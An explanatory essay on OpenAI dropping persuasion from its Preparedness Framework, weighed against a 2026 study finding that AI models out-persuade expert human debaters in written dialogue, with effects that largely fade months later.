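Propaganda was the main subject of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 misuse studies. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, still tracked persuasion, alongside computer security, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion. Its three tracked areas are biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement.

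OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune reported that OpenAI would address persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release. Some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter, or fold it into its existing rules.

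There is a reasonable case for the change, because the framework covers severe harm and it is hard to name a level of persuasiveness at which a model could cause a catastrophe. But monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun. A company also cannot learn from its own records what propagandists do with someone else's model, or how persuasive the next model will be.

Researchers outside the company have continued to measure that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people as persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. The researchers came mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted about something non-political.

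The models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for champion debaters. Debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them reached 9.7. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models lost their advantage over the trained debaters. That advantage appears to come from volume, since the models normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and only about 12 under these limits. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

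In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and canvassers who had worked for the same fundraising firm raised them by 7 pence.

This is a much stronger comparison with human ability than the Grover team made in 2019, when it asked readers to rate the style of finished articles. The design resembles that of the older persuasion studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues present their work as a continuation of recent chatbot experiments and an earlier AI debating system, so again there is no clear evidence that it derives from the older studies.

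When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which a propagandist would find hard to arrange with the public. These results give some support to OpenAI's judgement that persuasion should not be grouped with biological weapons, at least for a single conversation. They are a poor reason to stop testing models for persuasion before release, because people talk to chatbots repeatedly and nobody yet knows whether the effects build up.
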